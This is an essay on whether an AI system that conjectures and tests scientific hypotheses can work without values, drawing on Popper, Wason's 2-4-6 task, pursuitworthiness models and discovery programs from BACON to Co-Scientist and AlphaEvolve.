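# Can a system that forms and tests scientific hypotheses be built without any values?

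## Conjecture and refutation, and the argument that they require values

The hypothetico-deductive method is the standard textbook picture of scientific reasoning. An investigator guesses a hypothesis, deduces what should happen in some situation if it is true, and checks whether it does. If the prediction fails, the guess was wrong; otherwise it survives until the next test. The physicist Richard Feynman described the search for new laws in much the same way in 1964. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) opens with his description because computer programs now carry out a good part of the cycle. Its examples include a system that proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease and others that generated millions of candidate crystal structures.

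Whether such a program must have values has some practical importance. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a plan by LawZero, an AI-safety organisation, to build a highly intelligent system with no preferences about how the world turns out. They reason that a system without preferences has no reason to use its powers in any particular direction. One argument against the plan is that nothing finite can guess and test hypotheses without valuing some things above others. If this argument is sound, and "values" has the same meaning in it as it does for LawZero, the system cannot be built.

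### From guess to test

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the method its best-known defence in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). He thought that an observer needs a problem before knowing what to observe, so the hypothesis comes before the observations. It starts as a conjecture, meaning that someone puts it forward before the evidence establishes it. Many scientists had supposed instead that science starts from observations and generalises from them.

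1. Take a problem, usually something that existing theories fail to explain.
2. Conjecture a hypothesis that would solve it.
3. Deduce predictions from the hypothesis, preferably ones that nobody would expect without it.
4. Test the predictions by observation or experiment.
5. If a prediction fails, drop the hypothesis or amend it. If the predictions succeed, keep it provisionally and look for a harder test.

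Popper's favourite case was Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so during an eclipse, stars close to the sun should appear slightly farther from it than usual. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. The riskiness of this prediction impressed Popper. Everybody before Einstein would have expected the stars to stay where they were, and if they had, the theory would have been refuted.

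If hypothesis H implies observation O and O does not occur, H is false. If O does occur, H may be true, but so may any number of other hypotheses that also imply O. A general law covers unlimited cases, and nobody can check them all, so successful predictions never prove it, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. Popper gives the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which a single statement about Mercury's orbit can contradict but no number of such statements can establish.

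The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper distinguished the logic of falsification from its practice. In practice, the telescope may be faulty or the observer biased, so someone has to decide to accept the report of a failed prediction before it can count against a hypothesis. Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which a later court can overturn.

### The 2-4-6 task

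In an experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down their own triples and their reasons for choosing them, and after each triple he said whether it fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. Wason meant the task as a miniature of science, in which writing down a triple corresponds to doing an experiment and his answer to the result.

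The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six students announced it correctly on their first try. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers rise in steps of two, and one student never announced anything. Every triple that rises by two also fits the correct rule, so a student who tries 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, then 20-22-24 will hear "yes" each time and be no closer to telling the two rules apart.

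Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 triples beforehand, compared with 8 for those who got it right. Wason also found that the ratio of triples that clashed with a student's stated reasons to triples that agreed with them averaged 1.79 among the successful students and 0.24 among the rest. He connected success with the attitude that Popper recommends, a willingness to try to falsify one's own hypothesis.

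Now give a simplified version to a machine. It knows that 2-4-6 fits the hidden rule, and four candidates remain:

- H1: even numbers rising by two
- H2: rising by two
- H3: any rising numbers
- H4: any three numbers

Any sequence that satisfies one hypothesis also satisfies every later one on the list. The machine therefore learns nothing from a "yes" to 8-10-12, which all four candidates predict. A "yes" to 1-3-5 refutes H1, and a "yes" to 1-2-3 refutes both H1 and H2. A "no" to 6-4-2 refutes only H4.

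### Belief, utility, loss and reward

Writers on reasoning machines lean on a handful of technical terms. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, sets out the usual way of getting from the one to the other, which is Bayes's rule:

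p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

Here p(H) is the prior, p(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, p(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior. If the machine starts with a probability of 1/4 for each of its four candidates and then receives a "yes" for 1-3-5, H1 drops to zero and the other three rise to 1/3 each.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. A training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones on its training data, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. A reward is a score that a training process gives to behaviour, often based on its results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Losses and rewards shape a model from outside, so the finished model does not necessarily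 prefer anything.

### Four kinds of value and four places for them

"Value" covers at least four different things in these debates.

- An outcome preference is a preference for the world to turn out one way rather than another. A student who has bet money on H2 has one, and so does a student who simply likes to hear "yes".
- An epistemic standard is a criterion that makes one belief or theory better than another as a belief, such as accuracy or simplicity. Simplicity favours H2 over "rising by two, except that numbers above a million must fall", even when both fit every answer so far.
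- A research priority is a ranking of questions or hypotheses by how much they deserve effort. The machine might test H3 before H4, or leave number puzzles alone and work on malaria.
- A stakes judgment is a judgment of how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Wason asked for high confidence, but how high is high enough depends on whether a wrong announcement costs a moment's embarrassment or a patient's life.

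A person can have one of these without another. A historian, for example, may hold strict standards of accuracy about a battle and not care who won.

It also matters whose value it is, since a ranking may belong to the system itself, its training process, its designers or its user. For example, four machines might all try simple rules first, and print the same guesses in the same order, for different reasons. The first could have simplicity as a goal and choose its steps accordingly. The second could have been rewarded for simple guesses in training until it produced them routinely. The third could have been programmed by its designer to try rules from shortest to longest. The fourth could have been given only a list of four simple rules by its user.

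Popper imagined a machine that learns regularities from sequences of coloured counters, and he had no doubt that somebody could build one. But he pointed out that its designers would first have to decide which things count as similar and what kinds of law the machine should be able to find. Sterkenburg similarly holds that to call a present-day learning algorithm value-laden is to make a claim about the choices of the engineers who designed it.

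The users' share is large too. In the achievements that Bisht and colleagues review, human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. A program that searches for battery materials can optimise how well a material conducts ions or how easily a factory can make it, and people decide which. Bisht and colleagues consider this a shortcoming and want autonomous AI scientists to select their own problems, which would move research priorities from the user into the system.

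Fornasiere and colleagues use two classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, to distinguish training that gives a system goals or preferences from training that doesn't. One learns by log likelihood, a score that depends on how much probability it gave to the correct answers. They hold that this classifier has no goals, because its training objective follows naturally from making observations. The other learns with double weight artificially placed on one class, and they say it does have a preference. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, since a designer might double the weight on tumours because they judge missing one to be worse than a false alarm, without making the classifier prefer that tumours exist.

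### The argument

No one text seems to state the whole argument. Assembled from the philosophy of science and from writing about AI, it goes like this:

1. Any finite body of evidence fits endlessly many hypotheses.
2. A finite system can consider only some of them.
3. So it must rank questions, hypotheses, tests and errors, putting some ahead of others.
4. To rank is to value.
5. So a system that conjectures and tests without values is impossible.

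The closest thing to a standard statement of the argument, at least for learning machines, is the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. She argues that data never single out one hypothesis, so every learning program needs "canons of inductive inference", assumptions from outside the evidence that reduce the possible hypotheses to a manageable number. The traditional canons are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson then argues that social and ethical values enter when people choose among canons and when they decide how much risk of error to accept. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, a machine learning result which she takes to show that predictive accuracy alone cannot favour one theory over another.

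Johnson's conclusion is narrower than line 5 in one way and stronger in another. It is narrower because it concerns algorithms that work on real-world data and affect people, and she sets aside the choice of research topic, where everyone already agrees that values play a part. It is stronger because it concerns social and ethical values, which is more than line 5 requires. Her argument doesn't show that the finished program prefers anything, because engineers make the choices she discusses.

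Premise 1 is secure. We can treat a rule as a complete list of which triples conform. After any finite number of tests, infinitely many triples remain untested, each of which could conform or not, so infinitely many rules agree with every answer so far. Refutation doesn't change this, because each test settles only one triple. A "yes" to 1-2-3 and a "no" to 6-4-2 would leave the machine with four candidates with H3 alone, but only because somebody had already excluded every rule except those four.

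Premise 2 hardly needs defending for any system with limited memory and time. Wason's results suggest that it also matters which few hypotheses come up first. In 18 of the 22 cases where a student's first announced rule was wrong, the reason the student had given for the first triple reappeared as all or part of that rule.

Premise 3 combines four claims, that hypotheses, tests, questions and errors all need ranking, and the support for them differs. Hypotheses need ranking because of premise 2. Tests need it because there are infinitely many triples and a limited number of attempts, and questions need it because time spent on one can't be spent on the others. The case for ranking errors is less direct. No number of successful tests proves a hypothesis, so an investigator must choose between announcing it at some risk of being wrong and delaying to test further. A machine that reported its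 probabilities and never announced a hypothesis might avoid that choice, but it would still have to rank hypotheses, tests and questions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A library catalogue puts authors in alphabetical order without valuing some above others. If even that sort of ordering counts as valuing, the conclusion is true but uninteresting, and LawZero could accept it without changing its plan. If valuing means something richer, premise 4 needs an argument of its own. There are four kinds of value and four places to put them, so "without values" might rule out sixteen different things. Of these, only a need for outcome preferences in the system itself would threaten LawZero's plan.

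On a weaker version of the argument, a conjecturing system without values is possible but hard to build. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves locate the difficulty in training. A network with random settings has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal disinterested scientist they aim for, but the network may pick up goals during the optimisation meant to turn it into that scientist. The stronger claim, that such a system is impossible, is universal, so by Popper's logic a single counterexample would refute it. A toy program that solves 2-4-6 puzzles would be enough, provided everyone agreed that it had no values. The program would not answer the weaker version, which concerns large trained systems.

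A critic can challenge the impossibility claim in two places. One is premise 3, where the critic can deny that the system has to rank hypotheses at all, since it might draw them at random. David Miller's *Machine Guessing* describes Popper's view of science in roughly this way, as an endless round of blind variation and selective retention, like biological evolution except that reason helps with the selecting. If the guessing is blind, the system has ranked nothing at that stage, but it still needs a range of hypotheses to draw from and still has to select among its guesses afterward.

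One can also reject premise 4, granting that there are rankings at every stage but denying that each is a value of the system's own. Some may be beliefs, as when a chemist's prior reflects what the chemist thinks is true about crystals. Sterkenburg uses a similar case to argue that the step from underdetermined evidence to values is too quick, although he agrees that other sorts of value enter once people build real algorithms. Other rankings may belong to somebody else. In the 2-4-6 machine, the user chose the puzzle and supplied the four candidates, the designer fixed the order of the tests, and the machine does the arithmetic. This second reply is strongest while people still choose the puzzles.

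## Choosing which question to ask

Wason gave his students a puzzle, but scientists mostly have to find their own, and Popper thought they could not start observing the world without one. He began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He also told the story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society as evidence for science to build on. Popper remarked that collecting observations isn't useful, though collecting beetles may be.

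Even an observer with unlimited time would have to class things together to describe them, and things are similar only in some respects. In an example Popper takes from the psychologist David Katz, a hungry animal divides its surroundings into edible and inedible things, while a fleeing animal sees escape routes and hiding places. Scientists similarly classify things according to their problems, theoretical interests, conjectures and background theories.

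Popper called the opposite view the bucket theory. *Searching for the Searchlight Theory* explains that it treats the mind as an empty bucket that sense impressions gradually fill. Popper preferred to compare the mind to a searchlight, which has to be aimed because it can't illuminate everything at once. According to the glossary entry *Searchlight Theory of Mind*, prior ideas about what is worth investigating determine where it points.

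This makes a good case that something has to select what to observe, but a weaker case that the selecting is done by a value. Popper's list mixes needs and interests, which an observer cares about, with expectations and theories, which are closer to beliefs. A weather station records temperature but not the colour of the sky, and it has no interest in either. Popper traces the chain of earlier observations and expectations back to inborn expectations, such as a newborn baby's "expectation" of being fed. The designers of his coloured-counter machine supply its point of view, so a machine can select what to observe from a point of view that someone else chose.

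### Significant truths and ideas worth pursuing

Aiming for truth in general doesn't help a system choose a question. There is a true answer to how many blades of grass are growing in Hyde Park this morning, but it isn't worth finding out. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) that science should seek significant truths. As Khosrowi summarises this view in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a truth is significant if it serves people's practical needs or their need to know and understand, and which truths do so depends on human interests and values. People discover some of those values as research goes on.

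Khosrowi contrasts this with the older view that science aims only at truth or knowledge. If that were right, he says, and machines were better at finding efficient routes to new knowledge, perhaps they should set as much of the agenda as possible. But the older view needs a ranking too, because aiming for as much truth as possible doesn't put malaria ahead of the grass unless somebody first decides how to count truths.

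On Kitcher's account, a question's significance depends on people as well as on the subject matter, so a machine could not determine it from data about parasites alone. The machine could still learn what people need as a fact about them, just as a historian can learn what a medieval king wanted without wanting it.

Philosophers call an idea pursuitworthy if it deserves work, whether or not it deserves belief. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, point out that scientists normally accept an idea only after pursuing it, and that pursuit demands much less evidence than acceptance. It can even make sense to pursue an idea that everyone thinks is false, if the work would improve a modelling technique or rule out a rival with little effort. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that economy was the only serious consideration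 in choosing what to pursue, because there are so many hypotheses and checking each one takes so much time, energy and money.

### A cost-benefit model of pursuit

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues turn Peirce's thought into a formula. Pursuing a hypothesis can end in three ways: the investigators accept it, reject it or remain agnostic. Each ending has an epistemic value (EV), which is how far it serves their aims as people trying to know things, and a practical cost (PC) in time, labour and other resources. Multiplying each by the probability (Pr) of that ending, given that they pursue the hypothesis, produces an expected epistemic value (EEV) and an expected practical cost (EPC):

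EEV = EV(accept) × Pr(accept) + EV(reject) × Pr(reject) + EV(agnostic) × Pr(agnostic)

EPC = PC(accept) × Pr(accept) + PC(reject) × Pr(reject) + PC(agnostic) × Pr(agnostic)

Pursuitworthiness = EEV − EPC

Each of the three endings needs its own term for the resources used to reach it, because an idea may be easy to confirm if it is true but hard to refute if it is false.

Their example has a hundred competing hypotheses but no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that accepting the first hypothesis would be worth 20, rejecting it 10 and remaining agnostic 0, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its expected epistemic value is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10. If the work costs 8 whatever the outcome, its pursuitworthiness is 10 − 8 = 2. If the other ninety-nine each have an expected value of 9 and the same cost, each scores 1, and the first hypothesis is the best choice.

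Now a new method cuts the cost of each of the other hypotheses to 1 but doesn't change the cost of the first. Each of the others now scores 8. A laboratory with 8 units to spend can pursue the first hypothesis for an expected value of 10, or eight of the others for a total of 72.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues have in mind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Finding a shape by experiment or simulation can take weeks or months, but programs like AlphaFold take seconds. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 214 million predictions. The program gave biologists reason to pursue different hypotheses, even if nobody had changed their mind about which ones mattered most.

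Such a shift isn't always for the better. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "efficiency traps", in which scientists pursue poor ideas because doing so takes few resources. They connect this with renewed calls from structural biologists to study how proteins fold, rather than settle for predictions of their final shape. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry that automated selection may favour problems that need few resources and are easy to measure over those that are uncertain, slow or socially important.

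The formula does not specify where its epistemic values come from. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues leave this open deliberately, because the worth of accepting a hypothesis depends on the researchers' goals and interests. They also leave out ethical considerations for simplicity. Subtracting costs from benefits requires somebody to decide how much money a gain in knowledge is worth. A program could do the arithmetic without having any priorities, but someone would first have to supply the numbers based on their own.

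### Machines that recommend questions

Some programs already do more than calculate. SciMuse, a system built on a language model, proposes research ideas. When 110 research group leaders, mostly in the Max Planck Society, rated how interesting they found 4,400 of these ideas, they gave nearly a quarter a 4 or 5 out of 5. SciMuse's developers then trained two more systems to predict such ratings, for use when experts are too expensive to ask. Other programs predict which so far unconnected scientific concepts researchers will soon bring together in a paper.

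One of Khosrowi's four concerns about such systems is that their predictions influence what they predict. If a program forecasts that materials scientists will soon connect substance A with property B, some of them may read the forecast and investigate that connection. The program can influence them in this way without any wish to steer them. It might speed up work that people would have done anyway, prompt good work that they would have missed, or save them from bad work. It might also send them after worthless projects or crowd out valuable ones. Developers can test the forecasts against past research, which the program could not have influenced, but once scientists start following its advice, accurate forecasts may only show that they did what it suggested.

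Khosrowi also points out that whether anybody connects A with B depends partly on chemistry and partly on who has funding, whose papers are visible and who knows whom. A program that predicts these connections well has to pick up all of this. It is therefore a fallacy to infer that researchers should study something because they probably will. Some developers instead look for ideas that human experts would be unlikely to consider, but being unlikely to occur to experts doesn't make an idea worth pursuing. In both cases, he argues, a recommendation needs an independent standard of what is worth pursuing, and the developers haven't supplied one.

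Two further concerns are that the programs will recombine familiar ideas and miss new ways of thinking about a problem, and that research will become more alike if a few programs dominate. The first is a doubt about ability, which better programs could remove.

His last concern is that the programs largely ignore social, moral and political values. People need these values to decide whether a disease or a cybersecurity risk deserves attention, and what science should do about it.

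Khosrowi's concerns give good reason to distrust a recommender's ranking, but they don't show that the recommender cares about anything. SciMuse's companion programs rank an idea highly because it resembles ideas that group leaders liked, so they reproduce the group leaders' priorities.

### Discovery without human priorities

In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan makes the more sweeping argument that there would be no discoveries without human priorities. He observes that trees do not prioritise climate research and bacteria do not try to understand evolution. He argues that what people study and what they regard as a breakthrough reflect human values and needs, so discovery without human judgment loses its meaning and worth. Tan sees science as a problem of allocating limited time, attention and money. Even a goal as clear as curing cancer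 leaves choices to make, because nobody can run every possible clinical trial. He concludes that people can't delegate these choices to machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. My shopping list determines what counts as a successful trip, but somebody else can still do the shopping. Tan allows that AI might become good at making some of the choices, and his case then rests on accountability, since nobody can hold a machine responsible for choosing badly. That's a reason to keep people in charge of research, but it isn't evidence that a machine needs values to do research.

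Khosrowi describes, without endorsing, a stricter view that a discovery is significant only because humans played the right part in deciding that it is. Machines then cannot settle what is significant, by definition. This view would suit somebody who wanted to build a system without values, because the system's priorities would have to come from outside it.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, take the opposite approach. They want to turn curiosity, surprise, interest and novelty into quantities that a machine can compute and that are not specific to humans. In a simple version of curiosity that already exists, researchers reward an artificial agent for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well. Agents trained this way have learned to play many computer games without using the games' scores. Such a rule sets a research priority without anyone asking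 what people need. Used alone, though, it would rank studying an unfamiliar game above studying malaria whenever the game was harder to predict.

Krenn, who helped build SciMuse, and Champion admit that even with more than four thousand rated ideas, they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting. They also expect people to keep setting the overall directions of science and allocating its resources, even if artificial scientists succeed.

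### Leaving the question to the user

A system can take its questions from a user, or answer whatever anyone asks, instead of choosing them itself. AlphaFold worked on a problem it was given. Bisht and colleagues note that this problem had been formally stated for fifty years and had an unambiguous criterion of success. Google's AI co-scientist likewise ranks hypotheses for a research problem its users describe.

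This leaves much of the choice to the user rather than the system. The user decides whether the problem is worth solving and what would count as an answer, and those decisions also affect which test is best. For example, someone who only wants to know whether the rule behind 2-4-6 allows falling numbers should try 6-4-2 first.

Khosrowi doubts that the labour can be divided so neatly, for four reasons. People often work out their goals during an inquiry. Machine learning researchers, for example, found problems of bias and fairness that then changed the direction of their research. Users can't easily tell which other values a program's recommendations reflect. Scientists in a hurry to publish may skip the reflection and follow whatever the program suggests. And most existing recommenders can't take a user's values into account, though he says the AI co-scientist may be an exception.

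The last two are problems with present institutions and products. The first is more serious, but it shows only that users have to keep intervening, not that the system must have goals of its own. This is roughly how things work now. *SciΠvot* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of scientific judgment for automated research agents, describes human scientists as still diagnosing errors and steering experiments toward the research question. But the more often a scientist has to intervene, the fewer projects she can supervise, so anyone who wants to run thousands of projects day and night has a motive to build the priorities into the system.

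Khosrowi's point about hidden values applies even to a system that will answer anything, because of its training data. Scientific papers record the research that somebody chose to do, found money for and managed to publish. Failed experiments often go unpublished, and work from remote places or in unfamiliar terms may be missing too. Even if the user chooses the question and the system treats every question the same way, a system trained on this record will probably do better on a disease that wealthy countries have studied for decades than on one that they have neglected.

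The system must also divide its limited computing time, since two users may ask about malaria and grass at the same moment. It could serve them in order of arrival or give them equal shares, but somebody has to choose the rule, and equal shares favour easy questions, which need less time. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* presents BLAZE, a system that keeps this decision separate from the assessment of evidence. BLAZE reports how complete, traceable and well validated the evidence for a result is, but this is not a score of the project's importance. People decide on research agendas, major resources and when to stop.

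This stage, then, needs a research priority. In people, research priorities often grow out of outcome preferences. A funder, for example, puts malaria research ahead of counting blades of grass because she wants fewer people to die. The machine that works on malaria for her needs neither the priority nor the preference, because she can hold the priority and the designer can set the rule for dividing effort. The slant in the data comes from earlier funders, researchers and editors. If nobody supplied a question, the designer could have the machine pick one at random from a list. It would still find truths, but on Kitcher's account most of them might be about as significant as the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park.

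## Producing candidate hypotheses

Once somebody has chosen a question, the system needs hypotheses that might answer it. It could try every possibility or guess blindly, and neither method seems to involve ranking.

### Trying everything

Anyone who can state a hypothesis precisely enough to deduce predictions from it can also write it as a computer program that outputs those predictions. A program is a string of bits, so a machine could run every string of a given length and discard those that clash with the data, without needing a way to pick out promising ones first. Some strings would run forever, so the machine could run them all in turns, a few steps at a time.

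There are 2^100 possible 100-bit programs, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that checked 10^18 of them a second would take about 40,000 years to check them all. A 100-bit program is very short. The word "refrigerator", stored as ordinary text, takes 96 bits. Every ten extra bits multiply the time by about a thousand, so checking all the 120-bit programs would take about 42 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

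With unlimited time, the order of the search wouldn't matter, because the machine would eventually reach every program. It might still need a way to decide which of the programs that pass its tests to believe, such as Ray Solomonoff's rule of giving shorter programs more weight, but it wouldn't need to rank which ones to try. With limited time, the machine never reaches most programs, so the order determines which hypotheses it considers. Limited computing, not logic, therefore makes a ranking necessary here. Even a finite machine can do without one if the list of possibilities is short enough, like the four candidates for 2-4-6.

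### Guessing blindly

The psychologist Donald Campbell named the idea of blind variation and selective retention, which Miller finds in Popper. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, Campbell proposed that every real gain in knowledge depends on something that produces variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that the variations are produced without foresight of which will succeed. They needn't be random, so a systematic sweep like a radar's also counts.

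Going through all the programs in order is therefore one kind of blind variation, and guessing at random is slightly worse. A machine that guesses at random needs 2^100 guesses on average to find a particular 100-bit program, about twice as many as a machine that goes through them in order, because random guesses can repeat.

Blind variation becomes practical when selection can reward partial success. Suppose the machine gets a count of how many of the 100 bits are right after each guess. It can start with any guess, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the count, and it will have the right program after at most 101 guesses. The flips are still blind, but some wrong guesses now rank above others. Biological evolution relies on this too, since a slight improvement in eyesight helps an animal even if it still sees poorly.

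Refutation alone doesn't supply such a ranking, because it only separates hypotheses that have failed from those that haven't failed yet. Campbell himself thought people take shortcuts by trying ideas out in their heads, using knowledge gained from earlier trial and error.

### Rules written by programmers

The first programs to produce scientific hypotheses used shortcuts that their programmers wrote. Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* describes BACON, a series of programs by Herbert Simon and his co-workers that looked for laws in tables of data. If two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity came out the same in every row, BACON proposed that as a law.

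These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun (D, in multiples of Earth's distance) and the times they take to go around it (P, in years):

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

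BACON's rules rank simple ratios and products ahead of all other formulas. Simon's group supplied this ranking, which serves truth because the program keeps a formula only if it fits the data. Somebody also had to give the program the planets' distances and periods rather than their colours. Alai accepts the criticism that BACON was not really a discovery machine, because it found only laws that people already knew.

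AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, looked for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb. The rules proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and scored each task by how worthwhile it was likely to be. AM then did the task with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the idea of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them, which include the primes. It later conjectured, but did not try to prove, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

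Researchers disputed how much of this was Lenat's own judgment. He had written the rules with a good idea of what interesting mathematics looks like, and he could watch a run, name the concepts he recognised and steer the program toward them. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published descriptions did not match the program well, and that some of its rules seemed designed to produce particular discoveries. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another reason for AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language so well suited to mathematics that a small change to one meaningful concept often produced another. If they were right, some of the ranking came from the programming language.

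The dispute matters a lot for whether AM was creative but less for whether it had values, because Lenat supplied the rules whether they were general or tailor-made. AM ordered its work by how interesting each task was, using a standard that Lenat set.

Graffiti, a program that the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz began in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them) without scoring how interesting each conjecture was. Each conjecture was an inequality between two or more quantities that a computer can calculate for any graph, and Graffiti checked it against a stored collection of graphs. But inequalities that pass this check are easy to produce. If a quantity is always at least 1, it is also always at least 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Fajtlowicz therefore added a filter he called Dalmatian, which keeps a new conjecture only if it gives a tighter limit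 than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph.

One of Graffiti's conjectures was that in any connected graph, the independence number is at least the average distance between two points, counted in lines. The independence number is the largest number of points one can pick with no two joined by a line. For three points in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the independence number is 2. "At least 4/3" is tighter than "at least 1", so the filter would keep the conjecture even if the program already had "at least 1". It would then drop "at least half the average distance", which is also true but never tighter than the conjecture. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

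Graffiti tests whether a conjecture is true of its stored graphs, and its Dalmatian filter tests how much the conjecture adds to the others. Both tests apply epistemic standards, which Fajtlowicz supplied. People also chose the quantities and the graphs.

### Learning what to guess first

A neural network can learn from examples which hypotheses to try first. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) describes such a system for Odeen, a puzzle similar to 2-4-6 but with coloured shapes instead of numbers. Each structure is a row of six places, each empty or holding a red or blue square or pyramid. A hidden rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines whether a structure gets a green tag or a red one. The player sees 32 tagged structures and has to tag 1,176 new ones.

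Norelli's Critical Rationalist Networks, designed on Popper's principles, consist of two networks. The conjecture generator takes the 32 tagged structures and writes possible rules in words. The interpreter uses each rule to predict the tags. The system then picks the rule that gets the most of the 32 tags right and applies it to the new structures. Norelli trained both networks on 1,438 rules with examples, and tested them on 1,132 puzzles whose rules were not equivalent to any of the training rules.

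The system found the rule in 77.7% of the puzzles. A comparable network that tagged structures directly and also wrote out a rule found the correct rule in only 22.5%. This second network tagged 90.5% of structures correctly, so it often predicted well without finding the right rule. Norelli also tried a stricter version of his system, which kept a conjecture only if it got all 32 tags right and otherwise returned "unknown". This version found the rule in 861 puzzles and gave no answer in the other 271.

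The final choice among conjectures concerns truth, because it depends on their fit with the data, a criterion that Norelli supplied. The order in which conjectures come up is a result of training, which made the generator more likely to write the rule that explained the examples. More than 60% of the correct rules therefore appeared within the first 50 guesses, and more than 80% within the first 300. This order resembles a belief about which rules are probable more than a preference for some of them.

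Odeen has only 24,794 possible rules, so a machine could also do without the generator and check them all. Checking each rule against 32 structures takes fewer than 800,000 comparisons, which a computer can finish almost at once, and Norelli notes that this exhaustive search would find the correct rule every time. The list of rules is that short only because somebody wrote a grammar that excludes all others. He adds that whoever picks the training rules controls what the system can notice. If no training rule had included "pointing up" or "pointing down", the interpreter would have treated all pyramids of the same colour alike.

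### A tournament of hypotheses

Nobody has a grammar that lists every possible mechanism of a disease. Google's Co-Scientist, formerly called AI co-scientist, uses language models both to write hypotheses and to rank them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) explains the ranking by the need to save scientists' time and computing resources, so here too hypotheses are ranked because resources are scarce.

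A scientist describes a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language. One part of the system reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament. In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, using a simulated debate if they rank highly. The system scores hypotheses with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player with a 200-point lead should score about three points out of every four. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200 and gains points by winning, with more for beating a highly rated opponent. The system then combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses and adds the results to the tournament.

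By default the hypotheses must fit the scientist's goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Plausibility concerns truth, novelty concerns interest, and fit and testability concern usefulness to the scientist. The safety criterion is meant to prevent unethical or harmful research, so it is the closest of the five to a preference about outcomes. Google's developers supplied it, and a model can apply it whether or not the model has any preference about the danger. Scientists can add other criteria. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes another system with an Elo tournament, which ranks ideas by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, so the two tournaments could rank the same idea very differently.

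Co-Scientist has had some success in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues asked it for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, with no earlier preclinical evidence for this use. Experts chose three drugs from its list. One of these, KIRA6, inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-leukaemia cells. The system also had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a result that a research group had not yet published.

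These results are evidence for the whole system, including the experts who guided it, rather than for the tournament in particular. The experts picked leukaemia drugs from the top of the ranking, so nobody knows how drugs from the bottom would have done. Ratings rose as the system used more computing time on each of 203 research goals, but a language model produced those ratings.

### A score written by the user

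In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, the user writes the ranking rule. A human defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?" (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that gives any candidate program one or more scores. If the user wants large graphs with a certain property, the function runs the candidate, checks that its graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Language models propose changes to programs that have scored well, the function scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

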